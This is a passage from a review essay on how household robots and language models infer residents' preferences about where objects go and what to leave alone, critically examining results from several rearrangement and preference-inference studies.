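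This seems a sensible rule for deciding when to look for evidence about a particular home, but applying it requires knowing whether different households would choose the same place, which is slightly different from what the rating measures. Someone who always hangs her keys on the same hook would call their place fixed, even though nobody else could guess which hook. The study is also about finding objects, and knowing that a charger is usually in the bedroom doesn't help a robot decide whether to unplug it.

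### Why people put things where they do

Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, looked at the reasons behind people's choices. They proposed four:

- *Practicality*: the object suits that spot in the room.
- *Habit*: the things a person uses most are easy to reach.
- *Semantic fit*: objects that people use together, or for similar purposes, are near each other.
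- *Common sense*: the object is where most people would expect to find it.

In an online study, 63 people dragged objects onto shelves, tables and other places in pictures of a kitchen and a living room. In each room they arranged one set of objects from scratch and improved one existing arrangement. After each task they rated how satisfied they were and how far they agreed with 12 statements about their reasons for placing the objects, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine". There were three statements for each of four reasons. The answers broadly grouped by reason as expected, although one statement about common sense was just as closely related to practicality.

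People arranged the same objects quite differently. Fashae and colleagues measured the overlap between two people's arrangements by dividing the number of placements they shared by the number of different placements either of them made. Two people who each place ten objects and agree on five share 5 of 15 placements, for a score of 0.33. The average score was 0.33 in the kitchen and 0.22 in the living room, and a score of 0.22 is equivalent to agreeing on three or four objects in ten. Fashae and colleagues think kitchens have stronger conventions, since food goes in the fridge and utensils go near the stove, while a magazine could reasonably go on several tables. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, also found differences between people in 432 arrangements from 72 users.

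The table below compares the four reasons. The odds ratio shows how much the odds of being more satisfied rose when someone relied on that reason one standard deviation more. The last two columns show how often each reason came up when people explained their choices in their own words.

| Reason | Odds ratio for satisfaction | In 118 explanations of satisfaction | In 47 explanations of placements |
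|---|---|---|---|
| Practicality | 3.01 | 57% | 60% |
| Habit | 1.90 | 31% | 30% |
| Semantic fit | 3.10 | 27% | 4% |
| Common sense | 1.62 (not significant) | 7% | 15% |

Common sense was the only reason without a statistically significant link to satisfaction. The true odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.91 to 2.90, so the result doesn't rule out an effect. Fashae and colleagues suggest that the effect of common sense looks weaker because it overlaps with those of the other reasons. But they analysed each reason in a separate model, so this overlap couldn't have reduced the estimate for common sense.

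Their other suggestion is more convincing. Common sense may rule out placements almost nobody wants, such as cleaning chemicals beside food, while people choose among the remaining places for other reasons. If so, a language model could prevent a robot's worst mistakes but help little in choosing between two reasonable shelves.

Some other reasons depend on facts that nobody could learn from general text about homes. One participant wanted the spices in a drawer because of height, and another mentioned a toddler when explaining why the kitchen island should stay clear. A robot would have to find out about the toddler, but it might then know from text why the island mattered.

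Fashae and colleagues also built a planner that scores each possible arrangement on the four reasons and weights the scores by their importance to a particular person:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + w₄f₄

Each f is the arrangement's score on one reason, and each w is the weight the person gives that reason, taken from the questionnaire. GPT-4 supplies the common sense score, and the other scores use data on how participants had arranged objects from scratch. The researchers tested the planner on four participants with ten objects each. It matched the two participants with kitchen tasks on eight and nine objects, and the two with living room tasks on four and six. Its mistakes included putting crackers in the fridge and, in both living rooms, putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl.

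Four people are too few to show which kind of person the planner suits, especially since the rooms also differed. The researchers didn't test the planner with the same weights for everyone, so it isn't clear how much the personal weights helped. Because all 63 participants were arranging rooms they had never lived in, the study shows how people's tastes differ but not what they would want a robot to leave alone at home.

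### When household values conflict

Sometimes it is hard to decide which of several reasonable concerns should come first. *ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) describes a robot sorting a storage area's contents into bins for donation or disposal. It returns with an empty bin and finds a woman who has stopped to look through a box of personal mementos. The robot could carry on and finish the job sooner, or wait out of respect for what she is doing.

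Han and colleagues produced 8,707 such scenes, with 59,612 possible actions between them. Language models did most of the work:

1. A model wrote each scenario around a room, a time of day and a real respondent's details from the World Values Survey, such as country, age, health and household size. The respondents came from 64 countries.
2. It proposed 17 things the robot could do, each reflecting a different value, such as privacy or efficiency.
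3. It wrote how the people in the scene would react to each action, and another prompt used these reactions to label the value that the action put first.
4. An image generator drew what the robot would see.
5. Another model removed implausible material, and one of the researchers spent about 30 hours checking the remaining images. Just over half of the original 16,000 scenarios survived.

The researchers then tested ten VLMs that roboticists use, most of them small models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When asked for the most appropriate action, the models tended to prioritize safety, accommodating what people were doing, and considering their feelings. They gave less weight to privacy and to securing sensitive information. A robot with these tendencies might wait for the woman to finish with her mementos, but look too readily through a box of letters when she was out of the room.

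The models also did poorly at following instructions about which value to put first. When the requested value matched the action they would have chosen anyway, they picked a suitable action 65% to 80% of the time. When it conflicted with their usual choice, they did so only 13% to 25% of the time, compared with about 20% for random choice. This was partly because they didn't always identify which value an action served, but even when they did, they scored only 16% to 29%.

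After Han and colleagues trained one of the smallest models on part of the dataset, its score on conflicting requests rose from 18% to 78% on scenes it hadn't seen. The failure therefore seems to come from how developers had trained these models, not from a basic limit of small models.

Stronger models may already do better. The *LUDIUS* test with reversed household rules, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, gave evidence that models can adjust to explicit rules. But it used only 11 episodes, and its rules were more concrete than an instruction to prioritise privacy, which a model still has to translate into an action. Other factors probably matter too, because when Han and colleagues replaced the broad values with descriptions specific to each scene, accuracy on conflicting requests was still only 16% to 31%.

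No resident judged any of these scenes. One survey respondent, for example, is a 53-year-old woman who lives with her parents-in-law in a Libyan city. The dataset contains a language model's guess at what someone like her would think a robot should do in her home, but not her own opinion. Eriksson and colleagues found that models underestimate how much norms differ between societies, so the 64 countries in this dataset probably look more alike than they are.

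### Evidence from other countries

There is little direct evidence about how well American and British judgements apply elsewhere. The list of values in *ROBOT VALUES* comes partly from *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures* (Li, Milani and colleagues, 2019), which surveyed 301 Americans and 435 people in China. Participants read about 15 situations in which a home robot had to choose between norms, and rated each possible action from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

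In one situation, the robot overhears at dinner that a guest may be allergic to a dish. Both groups thought the robot should quietly tell the host. But Americans firmly rejected doing nothing out of politeness, rating it 1.7, while Chinese participants rated it 4.2. The researchers suggest that this is because food allergies are less common in Asian countries and people there take them less seriously. If so, both groups might value protecting guests but disagree about how much danger there is.

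In another scenario, the owner is in the bathroom when a fire breaks out or a pipe bursts. American participants preferred the robot to go straight in (5.4, against 4.3 for knocking first), while Chinese participants slightly preferred it to knock (4.8, against 4.6). A robot that learned from one group's preferences would therefore sometimes offend the other. But the Chinese participants were about ten years younger on average and more of them were women, so nationality may not account for all of the difference.

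In *Culturally Variable Preferences for Robot Design and Use*, Lee and Šabanović (2014) surveyed 218 people in South Korea, Turkey and the US about what robots should look like and do, and also found differences between countries. Neither survey asked whether a robot should move particular objects, so neither shows how people in Ankara or Chengdu would judge the desks in MessySurfaces.

Li, Milani and colleagues came closest to that question with a scenario in which a robot ordering groceries doesn't know how its owner wants to pay. It can ask, or it can work out the answer from past purchases. Chinese participants were more comfortable than Americans with the robot looking it up (4.5 versus 3.7), but both groups preferred that it ask.

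## Experiments that show the model how a home is already arranged

A robot can learn something about its owner's wishes without asking, by looking at how the home is already arranged. If Alice keeps tea on one shelf and baking ingredients on another, a new bag of flour probably goes with the baking ingredients. RLSP would infer this by considering what could have happened in the past to produce that arrangement. A language model can try to infer it in one step when someone shows it the arrangement and asks what the owner seems to want.

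This is an informal kind of state-based inference. Nobody has to list features or specify how the home changes over time, because the model already has rough knowledge of both, including that bananas turn brown on their own. But its answer mixes what it learned from text with the evidence from the room. If a robot puts the flour beside the sugar, it may have inferred Alice's system from the room, or it may do the same in every kitchen.

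### Inferring what each piece of furniture is for

Li and colleagues, who gave the example of the trunk used as a table, argue that the layout of a home "already encapsulates sufficient human preferences" for a robot to tidy it. They tell their robot only to tidy the house.

It starts from a *scene graph*, a map that lists every object in the home and records which ones are near, on or under each other. Each entry comes with a photograph chosen to show the object and its neighbours. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, then works through the map:

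1. For each receptacle, GPT-4V considers what is on it and around it and describes what people seem to use it for. A table by the front door becomes an "entryway organizing console".
2. A program groups nearby objects into areas. GPT-4V describes each area and uses these descriptions to revise its account of each receptacle, which lets it connect a sofa with the television across the room.
3. GPT-4V gives every portable object a score from 0 to 100 for how well it suits the place where it is now. A score of 50 or less means that the object is misplaced.
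4. For each misplaced object, GPT-4V scores all the receptacles in the home, then compares the best few directly and picks one.

An *affordance* is a use that something offers, so Li and colleagues call the map an *affordance-enhanced graph* once it includes these inferred uses. For example, GPT-4V first labels the trunk a "multi-functional storage coffee table" based on its surroundings and then, knowing that it stands in a lounge area, a "central lounge storage hub". A mug on the trunk should now get a high score, even though few people keep mugs on trunks. In another room, a desk holds a monitor and a laptop, so GPT-4V treats it as a workstation and has the robot move an umbrella from the desk to a place for shoes near the entrance.

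The system reasons this way only about furniture. By design, its descriptions of portable objects leave out their positions and neighbours, because these change often. So it infers what the desk is for without considering why someone might have put an umbrella there. In one simulated home, it treated a desk as only a temporary spot for a key chain and chose an organiser near the entrance instead. Li and colleagues present this as a better place, but someone who always leaves her keys on the desk would have to look for them.

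The scoring rule also favours moving things. GPT-4V is instructed to give a score of 50 when it is difficult to judge whether an object needs rearranging, and 50 counts as misplaced. The robot moves the objects with the lowest scores first, but it will eventually move the uncertain ones too.

### How often the system would move the wrong things

Li and colleagues tested the system in eight simulated homes with 188 receptacles. Seven volunteers steered a robot through each home and picked one to five suitable receptacles for each of 100 objects. A program then placed objects at random to make over 4,000 messy scenes. The table compares the full system with random guessing, with the trained system from Housekeep, and with a version of the scene graph without the inferred uses.

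| System | Overall accuracy | Share of misplaced objects it found | Share of its picks that were misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 57% | 59% | 82% |
| Housekeep's system | 64% | 71% | 83% |
| Scene graph without inferred uses | 77% | 81% | 90% |
| Full system | 83% | 88% | 91% |

The full system was also much better at finding new places. Its first choices scored 0.65 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the volunteers' ranking, compared with 0.27 for Housekeep's system and 0.18 for random choice.

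The scores in the last column of the table are less reassuring than they look, because random guessing scores 82%. About 82% of the objects were misplaced, so a robot could hardly avoid picking misplaced ones. The paper doesn't report how often the system picked an object that was fine where it was, but we can estimate it from the other figures. Out of 1,000 objects, about 818 would be misplaced and 182 in place. The system finds 88% of the misplaced ones, or 720. Since these make up 91% of its picks, it must also pick about 73 objects that were in place, which is 40% of the 182.

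In a real home with four misplaced objects and 200 in place, a robot with these error rates would move three or four of the misplaced objects and about 80 of the others. The 80 might well be an overestimate, because objects that people put somewhere deliberately may look more clearly in place than those in the test. The test objects that counted as in place were there by chance, some perhaps on a receptacle that only one or two volunteers liked.

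The same calculation gives 40% for the version without inferred uses. Knowing what the furniture was for helped the robot find more misplaced objects, but it didn't reduce the share of well-placed objects that the robot would disturb. Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from looking at each receptacle's immediate surroundings. The wider context of the room added 0.1 percentage points.

Adding two human-written scoring examples to the instructions made more difference. With them, GPT-4V found fewer of the misplaced objects (78%), but 95% of the objects it picked were misplaced. By the calculation above, it would disturb only about one in six of the objects that were in place. Li and colleagues preferred the version without examples, which had higher overall accuracy, and thought the examples introduced human bias. That choice makes sense in a test where most objects are misplaced, but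 in most real homes the version with examples would disturb fewer than half as many things.

None of this tests whether a layout contains its *owner's* preferences, because the homes had no owners and the right answers came from the volunteers' common sense. A comparison with TidyBot comes closer. Li and colleagues gave their system the same example placements that TidyBot learns from, but presented them as objects already in the room. It sorted 91.4% of new objects correctly, against 90.7% for TidyBot. GPT-4V could therefore infer someone's system from an arrangement without being told that the arrangement was an example to learn from. But the people in this test were imaginary, and their placements always followed neat rules.

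### Continuing an arrangement that someone has begun

In *ConSOR* (Ramachandruni, Zuo and Chernova, 2023), some objects are already in containers and others are on a table, and the robot has to put away the loose ones according to the system already in use. There are four possible systems. One groups objects by the kind of thing they are, another by the shop department that sells them, and a third by how people handle them. The fourth puts one of everything in each container, as someone might when packing several lunches.

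ConSOR is a small neural network, not a language model. It learned from nearly 8,000 finished arrangements, and its knowledge of words comes from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. It turns each object in the scene into a list of numbers, so that objects that should share a container get similar lists. It then puts each loose object into the container whose contents match it best on average. Because the lists also depend on which objects already share a container, a pen and a pot may get similar lists in one scene and very different ones in the next.

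ConSOR completed 98% to 100% of the scenes without a mistake. GPT-3, which received a written description of the scene and one example of each system, did so in 36% to 41% of scenes for the three grouping systems and 4% for one of everything. In one scene of the last kind, two containers each held a lettuce, a spoon and a wine bottle, a third held a similar mixture with a plate and a pot, and a fourth was empty. GPT-3 put all the loose plates and pots in the empty container. Most people keep their plates together, so GPT-3 apparently followed that general habit instead of the arrangement it was shown.

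The comparison is rather unfair to GPT-3, which saw four examples, while ConSOR trained on thousands of scenes made with the same four rules. Both also started with information about which objects were already in the right place, which helped them determine what to leave alone. Ramachandruni and colleagues say that identifying these objects is easy with a bag of new groceries and harder with things lying around a living room.

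### PARSEC

Real people arrange objects less consistently than rules do. *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* collected arrangements from 72 people recruited online for a test called PARSEC. Each person arranged six different sets of objects in one of 15 virtual environments, which included kitchen pantries, fridges, bathroom cabinets, bedroom dressers and display shelves, and left out anything they thought irrelevant. This produced 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object. The study removed objects from these arrangements to make about 110,000 problems, and tested the systems on a few thousand of them.

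In each problem, the robot sees five of a person's six arrangements as a record of past behaviour, and the sixth with some or all of the objects missing. It has to put the missing objects where the person put them.

The study compared these arrangements with ones generated by fixed rules, such as keeping soda cans and eggs on the top door shelf of the fridge. A real person's arrangements varied more than those generated by a single set of rules. One user put the peanut butter on different shelves on different occasions. The user seems to have cared about keeping it with the other sandwich ingredients, so in the test arrangement it went next to the bread.

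ContextSortLM, the study's own system, tries to allow for this flexibility. GPT-4 writes rules for each of the five past arrangements and merges the rules into one structured summary, which can list several acceptable places for the same kind of object. A program rewrites the current arrangement as a series of code commands, each putting one object on one surface. GPT-4 then continues the code with commands for the new objects.

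The main measure, *placement accuracy*, is the share of new objects that end up on the same surface as in the person's own arrangement.

| System | Past arrangements it sees | Sees the current one | Language model | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 5 | Yes | GPT-4 | 0.59 |
| APRICOT, without its usual questions to the user | 5 | Yes | GPT-4 | 0.53 |
| TidyBot variant | 1 | No | GPT-4 | 0.44 |
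| ConSOR | 0 | Yes | None | 0.37 in known environments, 0.31 in new kinds |

ConSOR got nearly every scene right when rules made the arrangements, but here it got about a third of the individual objects right, even after training on other people's arrangements from PARSEC. This may be partly because it groups objects by meaning, which is only one of the four reasons Fashae and colleagues proposed for where people put things. Three older systems without language models did worse, scoring 0.28 or less.

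The study also asked 108 online raters to judge 36 problems on which the top four systems had all given different answers. The raters looked at a person's past arrangements and marked every result that matched that person's preferences perfectly.

| Raters' verdict | Identical shelves in one column | Identical shelves in a grid | Different kinds of surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM matches | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
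| APRICOT matches | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot variant matches | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| ConSOR matches | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None matches | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

Each column contains only about 36 answers, so one rater can shift a figure by roughly three points. The raters were also strangers who had to infer the preferences from the same evidence as the systems, and some of those who chose "none" said they couldn't tell what the person wanted. When the raters ranked the four results from best to worst, few of the differences were statistically significant. They tolerated most variations but objected when an irrelevant object took up an easily reached shelf or a place with a particular purpose, such as the vegetable drawer. Common sense probably helps most in preventing such mistakes.

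### What explains the difference in scores

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* concludes that a robot should use both past arrangements and the current one. This is plausible, but the scores are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because the systems being compared differ in several ways at once.

At least part of ContextSortLM's lead of 0.15 over the TidyBot variant comes from having more past arrangements or from summarising them better, not just from having the current arrangement. TidyBot's method takes a single example, so the study gave it one past arrangement chosen at random and gave ContextSortLM all five. In environments that were completely empty at the start, and so had no current arrangement to use, ContextSortLM still made the fewest mistakes on average. The summary matters, since APRICOT used the same evidence and the same language model as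 ContextSortLM and scored 0.06 lower.

ConSOR has no language model, so its low score doesn't show that the current arrangement is uninformative either. In environments that already held eight or more objects, ConSOR made about as many mistakes as the TidyBot variant, so seeing those objects apparently helped ConSOR about as much as seeing one past arrangement helped GPT-4.

Nobody tested where GPT-4 would put the objects without seeing any of the person's arrangements, which would have been the most useful comparison for judging its general knowledge. A score of 0.4 on that test would suggest that most of ContextSortLM's 0.59 came from common sense, while 0.2 would suggest that most came from evidence about the person. The GPT-4 version also dates from June 2023, and a current model might make better use of both common sense and that evidence.

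Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, first removed the language model. They trained a separate small network for each person in PARSEC, using only that person's five past arrangements. These networks then placed new objects with the help of the current arrangement and scored 0.59, the same as ContextSortLM. Passing the objects with the least certain placements, about 23% of the total, to ContextSortLM raised the score to 0.61.

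So a robot with five past arrangements to learn from could do almost entirely without GPT-4's general knowledge. That knowledge could still help with objects missing from all five arrangements, because the small network starts with no information about any object and has presumably learned nothing about those. General knowledge could also help on the robot's first day in a home, when it would have no past arrangements. PARSEC doesn't test the first-day case, since every problem comes with five arrangements.

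*OMAR* (Kreis, Menon and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.6 Sol to decide where to add a product to a shelf of groceries and household products, based only on the current arrangement. A camera on the robot's arm views the shelf from several angles. The model records each product's contents and packaging type, whether it is edible, and whether it is standing or lying down. It then works out how the shelf seems to be organised and ranks the products that the new one could go next to.

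In 300 simulated scenes, the new product's similarity to its neighbours averaged 60% to 63%, compared with 50% to 53% for a robot that considered only where the product would fit. No person judged the results, and scores are higher when similar products are placed together, even if the shelf's owner would not group them that way.

In a further test, Kreis and colleagues made shelves in which one property dominated and the others were random, then compared GPT-5.6 Sol with a program that always weighted the four properties equally. The language model led by four or five points when the shelf followed contents, packaging or edibility, and by ten points (51% against 41%) when it followed orientation. Hardly anyone sorts groceries by whether they are lying down, so the model must have used the shelf itself, at least partly, rather than general knowledge alone. But 51% was also its lowest score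 of the four, so an unusual system was still the hardest for it to follow.

### Choices and accidents

ContextSortLM had trouble in crowded environments, where its average error was still the lowest but its results varied widely. It relied too much on its summary of past arrangements and sometimes put dissimilar things together. Stray objects in those past arrangements also misled it. If someone had once left a coffee mug in the fridge, the summary could record this as a preference.

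To handle the mug properly, a robot has to consider how it got there. RLSP can do this because it assumes that Alice usually acts in her own interest but sometimes doesn't. ContextSortLM and Li and colleagues' system don't explicitly model how the room came to be as it is. Li and colleagues ask GPT-4V what each surface is for, but not how the things on it got there, so it could label a chair as a place for coats because someone dropped a coat on it.

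A calculation with invented numbers shows what such an account would add. Suppose that 1% of people want a mug in the fridge and the rest want it in the cupboard. The first group puts it in the fridge 90% of the time, and the others leave it there by mistake 2% of the time. The mug is then 45 times as likely to be in the fridge if its owner wants it there than if they don't (0.9/0.02). The prior odds are 1 to 99, so finding the mug in the fridge raises the probability that the owner wants it there from 1% to about 31%.

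At 31%, the robot can't be sure either way. If it finds the mug in the fridge again on a separate occasion, the probability rises to about 95%, and it should leave the mug alone. If it has instead seen five arrangements, with the mug in the fridge in one and in the cupboard in the other four, the probability falls to about 1 in 20,000. The robot often can't tell a choice from an accident after one look at a room, but it usually can after several, provided that they are independent. Two sightings aren't independent if someone forgot the mug on Monday and it is still there on Tuesday.

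The calculation needs an estimate of how often people make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to produce one. A language model could provide a rough estimate, since people write about mistakes such as leaving their phone in the fridge. The model might also take all this into account without being asked, but these experiments give no sign that GPT-4 did so reliably.

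Collin and Ayub tested what happens when the current arrangement contains errors. They made a new set of simulated rooms in which a language model played the residents, each with a distinctive habit such as keeping everything within low reach, and then moved some objects to the wrong surfaces. With two of ten objects out of place, the share of decisions that ContextSortLM got right fell from 24.3% to 22.9%. With one of five out of place, it rose from 25.1% to 25.4%, which they attributed to chance. These effects are small, but ContextSortLM scored so low even in rooms with nothing misplaced that it may have been making little use of the arrangement. It ran on Llama 3.3, an older open model.

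In these rooms, the robot could also decide not to place an object, as the residents sometimes had. ContextSortLM made that decision for only 22% of the objects that the resident had not placed, compared with 56% for the small network, which had learned from the same resident's earlier omissions. But the small network found the right surface for only 17% of the objects that did belong in the room, compared with 30% for ContextSortLM. Being better at placing objects but worse at recognising when to do nothing is a bad combination for a robot that has to avoid side effects, although a language model had invented the residents' wishes here.

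### Explicit and informal inference compared

Nobody seems to have compared RLSP, or a similar method, with a language model in the same rooms. In theory, a language model should do better in the far-away vase case, and RLSP should do better in the last battery case. A language model might also handle the battery case, but only if its reasoning covers what must have happened before the robot arrived.

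The closest thing to a direct trial is *MARPLE* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates homes where two residents each do a chore, such as the laundry or fetching a snack. A solver watches a replay that stops early and has to say which resident is responsible for a particular change, such as turning on the washing machine. One solver is an explicit method that learns each resident's habits from recordings, simulates how each might continue, and favours the one whose simulated actions more often lead to the change. The other is GPT-4, which receives a description of two consecutive moments and reasons in words.

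Two human experts needed to see 48% of the replay, on average, to reach 80% accuracy. The best version of the explicit method needed 58% in homes it had trained on and 81% in new ones, while GPT-4 needed 95%. But that version also received sounds and statements of what each resident was about to do. With vision alone, the explicit method needed 85% in familiar homes and 92% in new ones, so in an unfamiliar home it was only slightly better than GPT-4. The explicit method also had a perfect simulator of the home, which no household robot has.

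GPT-4's mistakes are more relevant here than its score. On the questions about the shower and the laundry, it sometimes failed to find the right answer even at the end of the replay. Jin and colleagues found that it relied mainly on where the residents were and what they were carrying, and missed changes in the room. A robot that infers preferences from the state of a room has to detect those changes. This was the same 2023 version of GPT-4 that PARSEC used, so a current model may well no longer have this problem. The test would still not show whether a model could infer what the residents wanted, since a robot could identify who turned on the washing machine without being able to predict whether that person would mind the robot turning it off.

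## Experiments that add a user's examples, past behaviour or answers

A resident can give a robot information it can't get from her room alone by providing examples, letting it watch her, or answering its questions. All three take some of her time, so it matters how much they add to a language model's common sense.

### Learning rules from a few examples

TidyBot writes the user's example placements as lines of code. GPT-3 continues the code with a comment that states the rule behind the placements, then with commands that place new objects.

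Wu and colleagues tested this on 96 written scenarios set in living rooms, bedrooms, kitchens and pantries. Each scenario has two to five receptacles, with two example objects and two new objects for each receptacle. The system has to put the new objects where a particular user would. In one version of the test, GPT-3 was given only the names of the objects and receptacles, so it could rely only on what it had learned from text.

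| What GPT-3 had to work with | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Names of objects and receptacles only | 45.6% |
| The user's examples, without a summary | 78.5% |
| Its own summary of the examples | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the examples | 97.5% |

The scenarios have 3.5 receptacles on average, so random guessing would score between 29% and 35%. General knowledge raised the score about 11 to 17 points above guessing, and the summarised examples added another 46 points.

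The 45.6% doesn't measure how often general knowledge would suit a real household, because Wu and colleagues deliberately included many ways of sorting things. In 27 of the 96 scenarios, the user sorts by a property such as plastic or metal, and a model can't learn from general text which shelf someone has chosen for plastic. The model would presumably do better in homes with more ordinary habits. A model that guesses better without examples also doesn't necessarily learn better from them. PaLM, another early language model, scored higher than GPT-3 without examples (49.6%) but much lower than GPT-3 with them (75.7%).

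Without a summary, GPT-3 tended to fall back on common habits even when it was given the user's examples. For the user who kept light clothes in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, it put black and navy socks in the drawer and a beige shirt in the closet, as it had without any examples. Writing down a rule first seems to prevent some of these errors.

But a summary can lose exceptions. When GPT-3 worked from its own summary, it misplaced about 8% of the example objects, even though the user had already said where they went. A robot could avoid this by checking the user's examples before applying the summary.

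In a real room, the robot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly. The overhead cameras found 92.5% of the objects, the image classifier put 95.5% of those in the right category, and the arm succeeded with 96.2%. Multiplying these rates gives 85%, so GPT-3's choices added no errors. However, the classifier always picks one of the categories in the user's rules, even for an object that fits none of them. If the rules covered only clothes, the robot would treat a phone on the floor as a garment and put it in the drawer or the closet.

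Examples can also be pictures. Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Vision and Language Models for Zero-Shot, Personalization of Household Multi-Object Rearrangement*, gave GPT-4V pictures of completed place settings and had it add a different piece of cutlery. It had to infer which of seven colours the person liked and which side of the plate to use. It chose the right colour 81% to 99% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. Custom doesn't favour any of these colours for cutlery, so the model must have learned the preference from the pictures.

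It usually chose the correct side too, but after seeing where a spoon went, it put a baby fork on the wrong side in all 70 trials. Newman and colleagues suggest that the baby fork's wide tines make it look like a spoon, and that custom is less strict about where a baby fork goes.

### Which preferences general knowledge covers

TidyBot's users pick out examples that illustrate their preferences. A robot that simply watches a resident has to work out which of her habits matters for the job at hand. Xu, Yang and colleagues, in *Inferring the Unspoken*, test this with a benchmark called Preference-based Planning. It contains 290 preferences:

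- 75 about how to carry out a single action, such as filling a cup halfway.
- 135 about placement and handling, such as keeping fruit in the fridge.
- 80 about the order of tasks, such as washing things before cooking.

In each test, the model receives three demonstrations of a simulated person doing household tasks, without labels for the person's preferences. It then receives a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", in a new scene, and must name the preference that applies and plan the actions. Some models receive video. Others, including GPT-5.5, receive an exact written record of the scene and the person's actions, which rules out perception errors. The main experiments cover only preferences about placement and order.

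Xu and colleagues then removed the demonstrations, leaving only the instruction and the scene. The table shows how often each model identified the right preference.

| Model | Placement, with demonstrations | Placement, without | Order, with demonstrations | Order, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (text) | 92.5% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (text) | 89.9% | 82.5% | 76.9% | 18.0% |
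| DeepSeek v4 Pro (text) | 91.3% | 83.6% | 76.5% | 18.6% |
| Llama 3 8B (text) | 73.0% | 39.5% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (video) | 63.3% | 31.9% | 52.1% | 14.3% |

GPT-5.5's average over the two kinds fell from 85.3% to 50.4%, and most of the loss was in preferences about order. This makes sense because people write a lot about where food and clothes belong, and often one answer is much more common than the others. Whether someone tidies up before or after making a snack varies from person to person, and few people write about it. For placement, the demonstrations still cut GPT-5.5's errors by more than half, from 18.0% to 7.5%.

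The 82.0% probably overstates what general knowledge can do by itself. The prompt lists every possible preference, so naming one is a multiple-choice question. The benchmark's program also chooses the preference first, then a room, then objects relevant to the preference. If the scene contains apples, pears and a fridge, "fruit in the fridge" is a good guess partly because the program probably included the fruit to match the preference.

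Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fits this explanation. The model presumably knows about as much as GPT-5.5 about where people keep fruit, but it had to find the objects in images and scored only 31.9% without demonstrations. An exact list of the relevant objects therefore seems to reveal a lot about the answer. Testing models without either the scene or the demonstrations would show how much.

TidyBot's 45.6% and GPT-5.5's 82.0% both measure placement without any evidence about the user. GPT-5.5 is a far stronger model, but the scores also depend heavily on which preferences the researchers chose and how much the list of objects reveals. Neither score is a good estimate of how well general knowledge would work in a real home.

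### Behaviour compared with the state of a home

The scenes also contain no traces of a resident's habits that could have helped the models. The rooms are 50 ready-made scenes from a simulator, and a program adds the objects. The person in the demonstrations is simulated by a rule-based planner and never lived in the test room. So the benchmark compares general knowledge with observed behaviour, but it doesn't measure how well a model would do by looking at a room that somebody had arranged.

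In a real home, the way objects are already arranged could replace some of the missing demonstrations. A robot that finds fruit in the fridge has good evidence that fruit goes there. It would learn much less about the order in which the owner does chores, because a clean kitchen looks the same whether the owner wiped the counters before or after putting the dishes away. The robot will probably have to watch or ask to learn preferences about order.

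Few preferences about order concern what to leave alone, though, and the placement tests are only slightly closer to that question. In one test, the simulated person put fruit on the bed but put a DVD and a pen on a table. The new scene contained grapes, a banana and a pencil. Llama 3 put all three on the bed, while GPT-4.1 moved only the fruit. Xu and colleagues call GPT-4.1's answer accurate but also say the pencil should ideally go on the table, like the pen, so it isn't clear whether leaving the pencil alone was right.

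A robot can sometimes learn from a user's past behaviour when to do nothing. In Collin and Ayub's simulated rooms, one type of resident leaves 72% of the available objects unplaced. Their small network made the right decision for this type 77% of the time, compared with 26% for ContextSortLM. But a robot that never placed anything would have scored about 72%, so the network may have learned little more than that this type of resident seldom puts things out.

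### From a preference to a plan

Xu and colleagues also tested whether the models could act on a preference. They counted how many actions someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn a model's plan into the correct one. The table gives the averages for GPT-5.5.

| How GPT-5.5 planned | Placement (correct plans average 16 actions) | Order (correct plans average 36 actions) |
|---|---|---|
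| Directly from the demonstrations | 6.07 | 21.92 |
| In two stages, naming the preference first | 2.41 | 12.48 |
| With the correct preference supplied | 0.14 | 9.77 |

When given the correct preference, GPT-5.5 planned placement almost perfectly, so nearly all of its placement mistakes came from failing to infer the preference. Xu and colleagues conclude that inference is the main bottleneck, but this is less convincing for order, where 9.77 errors remained even with the correct preference. That is more than three quarters of the errors GPT-5.5 made when it inferred the preference in a separate stage.

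The two-stage method mostly helps by making the model consider preferences at all. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to infer the preference without writing it down reduced its placement error from 8.72 to 4.56. Having it write the preference down reduced the error only slightly further, to 4.28.

These scores count a missing action and a needless one alike, so they don't show how often a wrong guess made the robot move something it should have left.

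### Explaining a change in behaviour

A single change in someone's behaviour can reveal what they prefer to avoid. In an example from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a person steers a four-legged robot to a bin to throw away a can. The person steers straight to the bin when there is a shirt on the floor but goes around a drill, although the instruction mentions neither object.

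Their system uses the difference as follows:

1. A program compares the two routes. If they differ a lot and the instruction doesn't explain why, it assumes that the person has an unstated preference.
2. GPT-4 reads descriptions of both scenes, suggests preferences that could explain the change, and gives each one a probability.
3. If one explanation stands out, the robot adopts it. Here it is "avoid electronics". If none does, the robot asks the person.
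4. GPT-4 uses the preference to decide which objects matter in a new scene.

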